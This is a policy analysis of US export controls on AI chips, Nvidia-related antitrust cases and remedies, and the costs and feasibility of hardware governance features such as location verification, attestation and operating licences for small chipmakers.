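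Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Imports of these chips into Malaysia and four other countries with a high risk of diversion now also need licences, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

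The threshold for a significant amount is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines the speed of the chips with the size of the numbers they process. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that share work.

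Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators that have no other customers of this kind. The developer then has 7,000 chips, but no operator exceeds the limit. If the developer linked the ten sites for one training run, the sites might count as a single group, but the operators might not know about one another. Enforcement would be easier if one company owned all ten sites, because its records would show the total.

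The Bureau tries to fill gaps in what individual companies know by requiring exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

The rule also requires a data centre's owner or operator to get a licence for chips it already has if the data centre starts renting computing power above the limit to a restricted company. Operators that were already doing this when the rule was published had 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Those restrictions are a serious threat only to operators that expect to need more American chips. A supplier of comparable chips outside American jurisdiction would weaken the threat, so this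 control on data centres still depends partly on the market for accelerators.

The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. To use the exemption honestly, an operator has to know both who its customer is and what the customer is running, because a company that runs a recommender could rent chips for it and then train a general-purpose model on some of them.

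The Bureau's legal authority is also in doubt. It had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The Bureau now claims that the 2023 rule already banned such rentals. A government that wants to rely on the data-centre layer would be safer passing a clear statute than reinterpreting an existing rule.

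The same rule strengthens control over foundries and packaging companies. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The Bureau has reduced the ways they can show this when the chip's designer is in a country whose imports of such chips need a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that foundries and packagers need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Designers headquartered in Israel, for example, cannot qualify as authorized, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

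This closes a route for restricted companies that could set up a chip designer abroad, but it also makes entry harder for legitimate challengers. An established designer with approval can keep placing orders, while a new company in a country where a licence is required has to wait for one before it has any revenue. A government subsidising such a company would have to settle its licensing status before paying for the design work. For the designer layer, Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or a similar safeguard for exported AI chips.

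### How far antitrust reaches up the chain

In 2015 Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, abandoned a planned merger after American authorities objected. This is one partial counterexample to Akimitsu's claim that antitrust cannot reach layers of the supply chain in foreign or state hands.

Competition authorities can act on foreign companies, as when the European Commission fined Intel and China imposed conditions on Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox. ASML is foreign to the US government but not to the European Commission, which could investigate it under European competition law.

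Akimitsu's claim is stronger where a state controls the supply. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers use, and it banned exports to the United States in 2024. No American merger review could have reversed that decision. A higher gallium price would barely affect the cost of a chip, but a factory that cannot get any gallium may have to stop production. Western refineries could add to the supply because they already process ore that contains gallium, but someone has to pay for the equipment to recover it.

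Antitrust is also poor at creating competitors. In the body of his paper, Akimitsu makes the narrower point that a merger review cannot "compel a second firm into existence" in lithography. The 2015 case does not contradict this, because the authorities kept two existing toolmakers separate. They could not have done the same for ASML's most advanced machines, which no other company made.

*On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) profiled 25 leading companies in the AI supply chain and found that markets had become concentrated mainly because firms grew, and much less because they bought their competitors. It describes antitrust action in the chain as limited, with the toolmakers' merger and Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm as the most notable cases.

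The 2015 decision also affects today's controls, because Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron are still separate companies that answer to different governments. A Chinese factory refused by one may be able to buy from the other. A merger might have left the US government with one fewer company to restrict, but the merged company would still have had operations in Japan, so the US would probably have needed Japan's cooperation. Chip factories everywhere would also have had one fewer supplier.

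## Judging antitrust cases and mergers by their effect on control

Nearly all the competition cases about accelerators involve Nvidia. Any of them could lead to an order that changes what Nvidia owns or how it sells chips, and such an order could make a hardware rule easier or harder to enforce. However, an investigation is not a finding that a company broke the law, and many investigations end without a lawsuit.

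### Arm, Mellanox and the French inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, and the companies gave up the deal two months later, before a court had ruled. One of the Commission's concerns was that the deal would give Nvidia information about its competitors' unreleased products. Chip companies that license Arm's processor designs tell Arm about products they are still developing, and Nvidia competes with many of them.

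In April 2020, China allowed Nvidia to buy Mellanox, an Israeli company, for about $7 billion, subject to seven conditions, two of which it kept confidential. Nvidia had to supply Chinese customers fairly and stay compatible with competitors' products. It also had to give rivals information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of receiving the products, according to Engadget's *Chinese regulators are investigating NVIDIA for potential antitrust violations*.

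The Chinese market regulator opened an investigation into Nvidia in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the anti-monopoly law and the terms of the 2020 approval, and said it would investigate further, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). The announcement came during trade talks between the United States and China, so it may have been partly a bargaining move.

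According to Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July 2026, American export controls required it to sell weaker chips in China, and the regulator treated this as discrimination against Chinese customers. If that is right, Nvidia could not have obeyed both governments. The regulator had not announced its final findings by 3 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*. Since April 2026, Nvidia has been able to apply for the regulator to lift the conditions, but they remain binding until it does.

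Nvidia may have made a further commitment. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, said on 2 December 2026 that, to get the Mellanox deal approved, Nvidia had agreed not to move critical technology to the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed a "nonpublic agreement" at a Senate hearing the next day, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China*. It is unclear what technology the agreement covers, or whether it is one of the two confidential conditions.

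French competition officials raided a graphics-card company in September 2023, and press reports identified it as Nvidia. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, the French authority expressed concern about developers' dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in neoclouds such as CoreWeave. Nvidia says in its filing that the authority is asking whether gaming GPUs and data-centre GPUs are separate product categories. The answer helps define the market, which matters because a company can dominate a narrow market without dominating a wider one. Nvidia adds that the inquiry may affect export controls on gaming chips, which American rules treat more leniently in some cases than data-centre chips.

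### The US Justice Department's investigation

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's conduct since the Biden administration. In 2024 it was looking into accusations that Nvidia delayed orders from customers who also used other companies' chips, made cloud companies buy its networking equipment along with its GPUs, and perhaps charged more for that equipment if the customer chose a competitor's accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ* lists these accusations and explains that Nvidia had received a civil investigative demand, which officials use to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Nvidia denied the accusations, and a spokesperson quoted in Liberal.gr's *Nvidia* said that the company wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever solution is best for them.

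More recently, officials have explored whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of AI chips if they bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, an AI chip company, according to two anonymous people cited in a Reuters report that NDTV carried. Nvidia declined to comment. During a shortage, extra chips may be worth more to a customer than a discount, so a supplier could use them to win sales in a market where it is weaker.

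Groq designs chips for running AI models. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its chief executive and chief operating officer. *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* (Tom's Hardware) puts the price at $20 billion, while *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts it at $17 billion. Both figures are more than double Groq's last valuation of $7 billion.

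Groq called the deal a non-exclusive licence. Companies must notify the US authorities before a large acquisition, and the authorities generally count an exclusive licence as an acquisition but not a non-exclusive one. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The report's sources said that the department might fine Nvidia but probably would not require it to undo the deal. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal have called such arrangements "de facto mergers". Nvidia replied that the Groq deal showed the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs as designed. Groq still sells cloud computing, and in August 2026 it was raising 350 million dollars, partly from Nvidia.

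In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion. Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the platform to harm competitors. They have also examined Nvidia's purchases of SchedMD, whose software helps run supercomputers, and Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to other companies' computing platforms and not require Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

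On 12 November 2026 the news site Semafor cited two administration officials as saying that Nvidia faced an antitrust investigation. As NDTV Profit noted, Semafor did not say what the investigation covered, so it may be the same one. Nvidia is also a witness in separate criminal investigations of chip smuggling, including one into the data-centre operator Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. No antitrust lawsuit had been filed by early December.

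### What each remedy would do to control

A government that relies on controlling chips can ask whether a remedy adds independent chip designers, moves control of the firmware or signing keys, reduces what the supplier knows about its customers, or changes which country has jurisdiction. Competition authorities do not normally ask these questions, so the answers in the table are inferences from how each remedy works, not findings from a case. Orders about conduct mostly leave control intact, while orders about ownership may not.

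| Remedy | Adds independent designers | Moves firmware or signing keys | Reduces knowledge of customers | Changes jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on tying | Not directly | No | Slightly | No |
| Duty to open software interfaces | Not directly | Only if it covers firmware | Slightly | No, but it helps foreign designers |
| Blocking a purchase | Preserves one if the target designs accelerators | No, the target keeps its own | No, the target keeps its own records | Keeps a foreign target under its own country |
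| Unwinding a purchase | Only if the target can recover its staff and technology | Yes, for the target's products | Yes | Possibly, if the target is foreign |
| Splitting the company | Only if both parts design accelerators | Probably | Yes | Depends on who ends up owning the parts |

A ban on tying would stop Nvidia from making a customer's supply of accelerators depend on what else the customer buys. Nvidia would still design the chips, sign the firmware and record each sale. It might learn slightly less about how customers use the chips if they bought networking equipment elsewhere, because a supplier that also sells the network can estimate how many accelerators a customer has linked together.

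The ban would affect control mainly by helping challengers grow. In the earlier model, the governed share was 0.887 when the leader had 86 percent of the market. If the ban moved ten percentage points of the market from the leader to the others, the governed share would fall to 0.842. The others would have to raise their compliance rate from 0.5 to about 0.69 to bring it back to 0.887.

The wording of such a ban could do more damage than the lost market share. China's Mellanox case shows how a duty to treat customers equally can conflict with export controls. An American order would presumably allow Nvidia to refuse sales that the law prohibits, but Nvidia may have suspicions about a reseller that it cannot prove. If the order did not allow refusals on suspicion, Nvidia might supply the reseller to avoid breaching the order. But an order that allowed them too freely would let Nvidia claim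 to be suspicious of any customer that bought from AMD.

Someone would also have to monitor the ban. An auditor would need to see purchase orders, delivery dates and allocation decisions, which would also be useful to a compute regulator. The order imposing the ban would have to permit sharing these records with the regulator, because competition authorities usually have to keep such evidence confidential.

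A mild duty to open software interfaces would require Nvidia to publish enough about CUDA for other companies to run CUDA programs on their own chips. This would make it easier for challengers to win customers, but it would not fund the design of new chips. A stronger duty would let outsiders replace the low-level software on Nvidia's chips. If that included the firmware, a buyer could remove location verification.

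A court that orders Nvidia to disclose interfaces to competitors could exempt its signing keys and the firmware that checks a chip's location. The 2002 judgment in the US case against Microsoft included a similar exemption. It required Microsoft to disclose interfaces that other companies' software needed to work with Windows, but exempted anything whose disclosure would compromise the security of encryption or authentication systems, including keys.

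Published interfaces would help chip designers everywhere, including those outside American jurisdiction. If programs written for CUDA ran well on Huawei's chips, a customer that Nvidia refused to supply would lose less by switching. A court could limit disclosure to licensed competitors, but then it would have to decide which foreign companies qualify. Other governments can also impose disclosure duties, as China did with its 90-day rule for Mellanox products.

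The effect of blocking a purchase depends on what the target makes. If Nvidia had tried to acquire Groq outright and an authority had stopped it, Groq would have remained a separate accelerator designer with its own engineers, firmware keys and sales records. The government would have had another company to inspect, but an American export rule would still have bound both companies. Hugging Face does not design accelerators, so blocking the Hugging Face purchase would instead keep information about which models developers download separate from Nvidia's information about who buys chips.

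Unwinding a deal is harder than blocking it. A court could cancel Nvidia's licence, but it could not make Groq's former executives return. The New York Times' sources considered a fine possible, but it would change none of the four answers and could be small. If the offence were failing to notify the authorities of an acquisition, the maximum penalty at the 2025 rate would be $53,088 a day. A year of that would cost Nvidia about $19 million, or 0.1 percent of a $20 billion deal.

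Buying a foreign company can also change which government has jurisdiction over it. Nvidia's attempted purchase of Arm, a British company, would have brought Arm's processor designs under American ownership. Nvidia did bring Mellanox under American ownership, but if Moolenaar is right, it had to promise China that it would keep some technology out of the United States. Such a promise is a conduct remedy, and conduct remedies can weaken control when they affect which government's inspectors can visit the engineers and equipment.

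Splitting Nvidia would raise the largest problems. Tom's Hardware reported that President Trump was tempted to break the company up, but unless Nvidia agreed, a court would first have to find that it had broken the law. The consequences would depend on where the court divided the company. Separating the networking business from the accelerators would add no accelerator designer and would leave the chips' firmware where it is, but neither company would then have full information about its customers' clusters.

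If a court split a company's accelerator business into two competitors, it would have to decide who signs firmware for the chips already in use. Suppose each competitor kept a copy of the existing signing key and had an independent 5 percent chance of having it stolen. The chance of at least one theft would rise from 5 percent to 9.75 percent, and either theft would expose all the old chips. If only one company kept the key, the other would have to rely on a competitor to update its own customers' chips. New chips could use separate keys, so that one theft would compromise only one company's new chips.

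The split would also divide the sales records, so a buyer that ordered 600 chips from each company would look like a medium-sized customer to both. However, Nvidia's knowledge is already limited. Huang told senators that it had no system for checking whether Chinese companies that use cloud services in Singapore and Malaysia are on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. A split would therefore lose more information about direct buyers than about companies that rent chips.

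### When rivals agree on a hardware feature

Competition law can also make a control harder to introduce. If there were six chip designers, each might hesitate to build in location verification unless the others did the same. They could agree to introduce it together, as in the compromise that Belfield and Hua considered, but someone might then accuse them of collusion.

American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing automatically, but they usually judge technical standards under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement among chip designers on how a chip proves its location would probably get this more lenient treatment. If the designers also agreed to add 50 dollars to the price of every chip to pay for the feature, they would be fixing prices.

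Companies can use even a genuine safety standard to exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. The US Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law, even though the code concerned fire safety and many local governments adopted it. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Court allowed a lawsuit over gas companies' refusal to supply gas for burners that lacked a trade association's seal of approval. Designers and foundries that agreed not to make chips without a certified location feature could face a similar lawsuit from a competitor that failed to get certified.

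Open participation reduces this risk because challengers can object before the standard is final. A 2004 US statute requires courts to apply the rule of reason to standards organisations that have open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. If these organisations notify the authorities of their work, the statute also limits the damages they can owe. It does not protect the companies that take part, so a chip designer could still be liable for manipulating a vote.

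Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standards agreement will normally not restrict competition if participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, companies are free not to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The freedom not to comply is a problem for compute governance because anyone trying to evade controls could look for a supplier that hasn't adopted the standard. A binding agreement could still be legal, but the chip designers would have to show that it restricts competition no more than necessary and that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. It is uncertain how far improved international security would count as a benefit to the people who buy chips.

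Companies can also break the law by agreeing to do too little. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros because they and Daimler had agreed on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and so avoided competing to clean it better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their using a common filler neck for the tanks. A common message format for location checks would be like the filler neck, while an agreement among designers to check a chip's location at most once a month would be more like the agreement on tank size.

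A government can avoid most of these problems by requiring the feature by law, since companies that separately obey a law have not made an agreement. Informal encouragement does not give companies the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known of and approved their efforts to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that this did not protect them. European courts likewise excuse companies only if the law leaves them no freedom to compete.

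The Defense Production Act lets the US government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors for national defence. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that a less anti-competitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. A sponsored agreement could help chip designers develop a common feature before Congress is ready to make one compulsory.

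### Attaching a governance duty to a remedy

A court that splits a company can also require the resulting companies to support national security. The US Defense Department opposed breaking up AT&T, then the national telephone monopoly, because the department relied on a unified network. Under the 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, and those companies had to maintain a central organisation as a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

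If Nvidia were split, a similar order could require the new company to keep location verification in its chips, protect its signing keys and give the government sales records in a common format. It could also require any later buyer to accept the same duties. Suppose the leader with 86 percent of the market became two companies with 43 percent each. If both kept a compliance rate of 0.95, the governed share would stay at 0.887. If the new company's rate fell to 0.5, the governed share would fall to 0.694. The duties could therefore preserve up to 19 percentage points of coverage.

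But the order would not bind AMD or Google, since they would not be parties to the case. It would also expire, as the Microsoft judgment did in 2011. If a divested company were the only one with the duty, it would have higher costs than its competitors, which would be an odd result for an antitrust remedy.

Critics could also object that antitrust courts should protect competition and leave security to other institutions. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had banned competitive bidding because they thought low prices would lead to unsafe work, and the Court held that such arguments against competition belonged in Congress. The case was about whether safety could justify restricting competition, so it does not settle what duties a court may impose after finding a violation. But a remedy is supposed to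 address the violation, and a judge who found that Nvidia had tied its networking equipment to its GPUs would struggle to explain why the remedy included location verification. A settlement would leave more freedom to include such a requirement, because Nvidia would have agreed to the terms.

The Mellanox case supports the objection. If competition authorities can demand promises about where technology is kept, companies may have to make concessions that have little to do with competition to get approval. The United States would find it harder to complain about this if its own antitrust orders made similar demands.

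Governments can keep competition decisions separate from security decisions even when both concern the same company. During the review of Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm, a British minister used separate legal powers to have the deal examined on national security grounds. If the United States split Nvidia, it could require location verification through an export rule that applied to every chip designer. The antitrust court would then need to settle only the questions created by the split, such as who keeps the old signing keys and who updates the chips that depend on them.

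## Choosing a hardware feature and pricing it for a small chipmaker

An export rule that binds every chip designer has to specify what they must build or do. The options range from letting an inspector count the chips to designing a chip that stops working when its licence runs out. More demanding features generally give a government more control over a chip after its sale, but they also take more engineering, which is harder for a small designer to afford.

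The kind of change also affects how soon a feature can be introduced and which chips can have it. A company can change its paperwork within weeks. It can install new firmware, the low-level software stored in a device, on chips that customers already own. New silicon, a change to the circuits themselves, has to wait for the next generation of chips and can't be added to earlier ones. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers only checks that a government could introduce in about a year, a limit that few features requiring new silicon could meet.

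The table goes from the least to the most demanding feature. The last column is an inference from how each feature works.

| Feature | What has to change | Could a challenger with a different architecture build it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical audits and inventories | Paperwork | Yes, immediately |
| Location verification by timed signals | Firmware or other software, if the chip already has a protected key | Yes, but a chip without such a key needs new silicon first |
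| Attestation | Firmware, if the chip has a protected key and can securely measure its own software; otherwise new silicon | Yes, with its own keys and certificates |
| Tamper evidence | Packaging or enclosures, sometimes silicon | Yes, but it may not be able to reuse another company's design |
| Hardened security module | New silicon | Yes, at high cost if it works alone |
| Operating licence | Firmware for an early version, a security module for a robust one | Yes, with the same difficulties as the module |

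### Physical audits and inventories

In an audit, an inspector visits a data centre with a list of serial numbers and checks that the chips are there. The inspector can check a random sample instead of every chip. If one chip in twenty is missing, a sample of 59 serial numbers has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip, since $1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$. The required sample barely grows with the size of the site, so an audit costs less per chip at a large data centre than at a small one.

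The chip designer only has to record serial numbers and include a right of access in its sales contracts, which a challenger can do as easily as Nvidia. Nvidia plans to keep checking after delivery that its chips are still at the approved site, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA will Einsatzorte und Cloud-Zugriffe stärker kontrollieren*.

An audit shows only where the chips were on the day of the visit. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre, where inspectors could see them, and later sent them to China. Repeated visits help, especially unannounced ones. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) complains that a House version of the bill would accept "periodic" audits,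 which need not be random. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but this point doesn't require it. Frequent visits need staff, however, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security's resources as extremely constrained.

### Location verification by timed signals

A government can check a chip's location every day without sending anyone. A trusted server, often called a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay gives the maximum distance between the chip and the server.

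The limit comes from the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most $300t$ kilometres there and back. The chip's distance $d$ from the server, in kilometres, therefore satisfies

$$d \le \frac{300\,t}{2} = 150\,t.$$

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Even the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or in mainland China. A LessWrong post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, uses the same calculation to set the longest acceptable reply time. It divides the round-trip distance to the border by the speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond, which gives about 13 milliseconds in this case.

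A fast reply can show that a chip is outside China, but a slow one only gives investigators a reason to look. Every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum distance, so after 20 milliseconds it could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, an area that includes both Singapore and Guangzhou. A chip in Singapore could take that long to reply on a slow network. Replies are also delayed because signals in optical fibre travel at only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its answer.

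The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that software-only location verification was feasible in the near future. It estimated that setting up such a system and maintaining it for several years would likely cost under $1 million. Timed signals are less precise than satellite positioning but, IAPS points out, harder to falsify. CNAS (2025) also recommended that chip designers add software-based location verification so that owners could prove their chips were not in China.

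A firmware update would be enough to add location verification to Nvidia's chips, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. That is partly because Nvidia has already built the necessary security functions. TRT World reported in *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* that Nvidia's location software relied on the confidential-computing functions of its latest chips, and that the company was still exploring support for older models. A challenger can use the same method with any architecture because the calculation doesn't depend on how the chip works. But if its chips have no protected key, it can't use the method until its next design.

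In March 2026 the US Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip-tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could implement such mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Even if Foster is right, a small chip designer may not have the engineers to do the same.

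### The CSET comparison

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways of locating exported chips in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the findings in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The researchers considered physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation using satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or timed signals. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

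The researchers then compared the two qualifying methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one favourable choice of numbers, although a simulation cannot test the assumptions that all its scenarios share.

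A method that finds more chips per dollar overall can still be more expensive for a particular company. Suppose, using invented figures, that a challenger has sold 20,000 chips to ten data centres and that one audit costs $20,000. Auditing every site once a year would cost $200,000, or $10 a chip. If developing location verification would cost $50 million, the same money would pay for 250 years of audits, so a small company with a few large customers might reasonably choose audits. If the company could add the feature for $1 million, that would pay for only five years of audits.

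Timed signals also have limits that more spending cannot remove. *A la caza del chip de IA* (El Español, 2026) reports CSET's analysis that, even under the best conditions, they could hardly locate a chip more precisely than to about 20 kilometres, which corresponds to only 0.13 milliseconds of unexplained delay. That is precise enough to show that a chip has moved to another country, but perhaps not to distinguish between two data centres in the same region. A chip that is switched off, in storage or offline cannot respond. Inspectors therefore still have to follow up, and Tavenner quotes Feldgoise calling physical inspections a useful supplement for this purpose.

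A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The example shows that location verification would not replace the checks on data-centre customers that the remote-access rule requires. It does not support the article's conclusion that tracking is not feasible at scale, because a server can check which country a chip is in without any information about the user.

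It is uncertain how much location verification would reduce smuggling. Feldgoise expected it to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thought it impossible to know how much smuggling it would deter, if any. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are rough because researchers have to guess how much smuggling went undetected.

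### Attestation and tamper evidence

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity and configuration. When the chip starts, its hardware calculates a short digital summary of its firmware and signs the summary with the chip's key. An outside party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the summary with those of approved firmware versions. If someone has changed the firmware, its summary won't match any of them.

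Companies already use attestation for ordinary security. According to CNAS, Google uses hardware mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* explains that Nvidia puts a certificate in each data-centre GPU during manufacture, and that its Fleet Intelligence service uses the certificate to sign measurements such as power use, temperature and network delay. Location verification needs at least the identity part of attestation, so that the server can identify which chip replied.

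A challenger with suitable hardware could write the firmware itself. It would also have to give every chip a unique key during manufacture, protect the master keys that sign the certificates, and keep its list of approved firmware up to date for as long as customers use the chips. A start-up with 50 engineers may find these continuing duties harder than writing the firmware.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying a GPU by its "fingerprint" instead, using the small physical differences between chips of the same model. Their method recognised up to 100 percent of the GPUs in small tests, but a system for export control would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips, including ones that have aged or run hot for years. A challenger would probably have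 to develop and test a version for its own circuits.

Tamper evidence shows whether someone has physically interfered with the hardware, much as the seal on a medicine bottle shows whether someone has opened it. It does not prevent tampering, and it is most useful if inspectors occasionally visit to check for signs of it. The feature can be part of the chip's package, the circuit board or an enclosure around them. Depending on the design, a company may be able to add it without changing the processor.

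NIST, the US standards agency, has studied ways to detect modified hardware through physical measurements and concluded that no single approach would solve the problem. Chips with different shapes may also need different protection. An enclosure made for a GPU card would not work for Cerebras, an American challenger whose accelerator takes up most of a silicon wafer. Any enclosure must also release the heat from a chip that may draw a kilowatt or more.

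### A security module and operating licences

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed a more ambitious design in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-performance data-centre accelerator would contain a hardened security module, a protected component that checks whether the chip's firmware is genuine and up to date. If it isn't, the module would stop the chip from operating. Customers would therefore have to install fixes for security flaws.

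AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the necessary functions. The report estimated that leading firms could close the remaining gaps in 18 months to four years. Most of the difficulty is in hardening the chips against attack. Companies do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, but under export controls, that attacker may be the chip's owner.

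The estimate of 18 months to four years is for leading firms, and a small firm could take longer. Designers release a new generation every year or two, so even 18 months could make a challenger miss one. A challenger could put a module into any kind of accelerator, but it would have to connect the module to the circuits that start the chip and load its firmware, and those circuits differ between architectures.

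The module can also enforce an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If investigators discover that a chip has gone to a banned buyer, the issuer can refuse to renew its licence. CNAS also describes an offline version, in which a licence permits a set amount of computation. If a licence allows $10^{22}$ operations and a chip performs $10^{15}$ a second, the licence lasts $10^7$ seconds, or about 116 days. The chip then slows down or stops until its owner installs a new licence. Unlike location verification, this would work on chips that are never online.

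Operating licences put honest customers at risk, because a technical fault or a diplomatic dispute could stop their data centres. The Chip Security Act does not require such licences. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the act as requiring a kill switch.

CNAS describes another feature, which limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed. A buyer could then use the chips for smaller jobs but could not link enough of them to train a leading model. This feature depends more on architecture than the others do because designers connect their chips in different ways, so a limit written for Nvidia's links would not work on a competitor's.

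A government that only wants to know whether chips have left the approved country can probably manage with timed signals and audits. It has a better case for security modules if it is selling to countries where its inspectors cannot go, or if it wants to control what a buyer does with the chips. Requiring the module from every chipmaker in case it becomes useful later would burden small makers for an uncertain benefit.

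### How a fixed cost falls on a small maker

If a feature has a fixed cost $F$ and a designer sells $N$ chips at price $p$, the feature adds $F/N$ to the cost of each chip, which is $F/(pN)$ of the price. The table applies this to a large maker that sells 5 million chips and a small one that sells 20,000, both at $30,000 a chip. The sales, prices and costs are assumptions, except for the cost in the last row, which is the top of the IAPS estimate and is applied as if each maker had to pay for a whole system alone.

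| Fixed cost to each maker | Large maker | Small maker |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million to develop its own feature | $10 a chip (0.03%) | $2,500 a chip (8.3%) |
| $5 million to integrate a shared module | $1 a chip (0.003%) | $250 a chip (0.8%) |
| $1 million for software alone | $0.20 a chip (under 0.001%) | $50 a chip (0.2%) |

An added cost of $10 a chip would be negligible for the large maker. If the small maker had a gross margin of 20 percent, or $6,000 a chip, an added cost of $2,500 would take more than two-fifths of that margin. The small maker could not easily pass the cost on, because its customers could buy from a rival whose costs had risen by only $10. With the shared module, the difference in added cost between the two makers falls from $2,490 a chip to $249.

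The small maker's disadvantage comes from the fixed cost. A $20 security component adds $20 per chip for both makers, assuming the large one gets no discount. But a company would have to sell about 167,000 chips to keep a $50 million fixed cost below 1 percent of the chip price. With the shared module, it would have to sell about 17,000.

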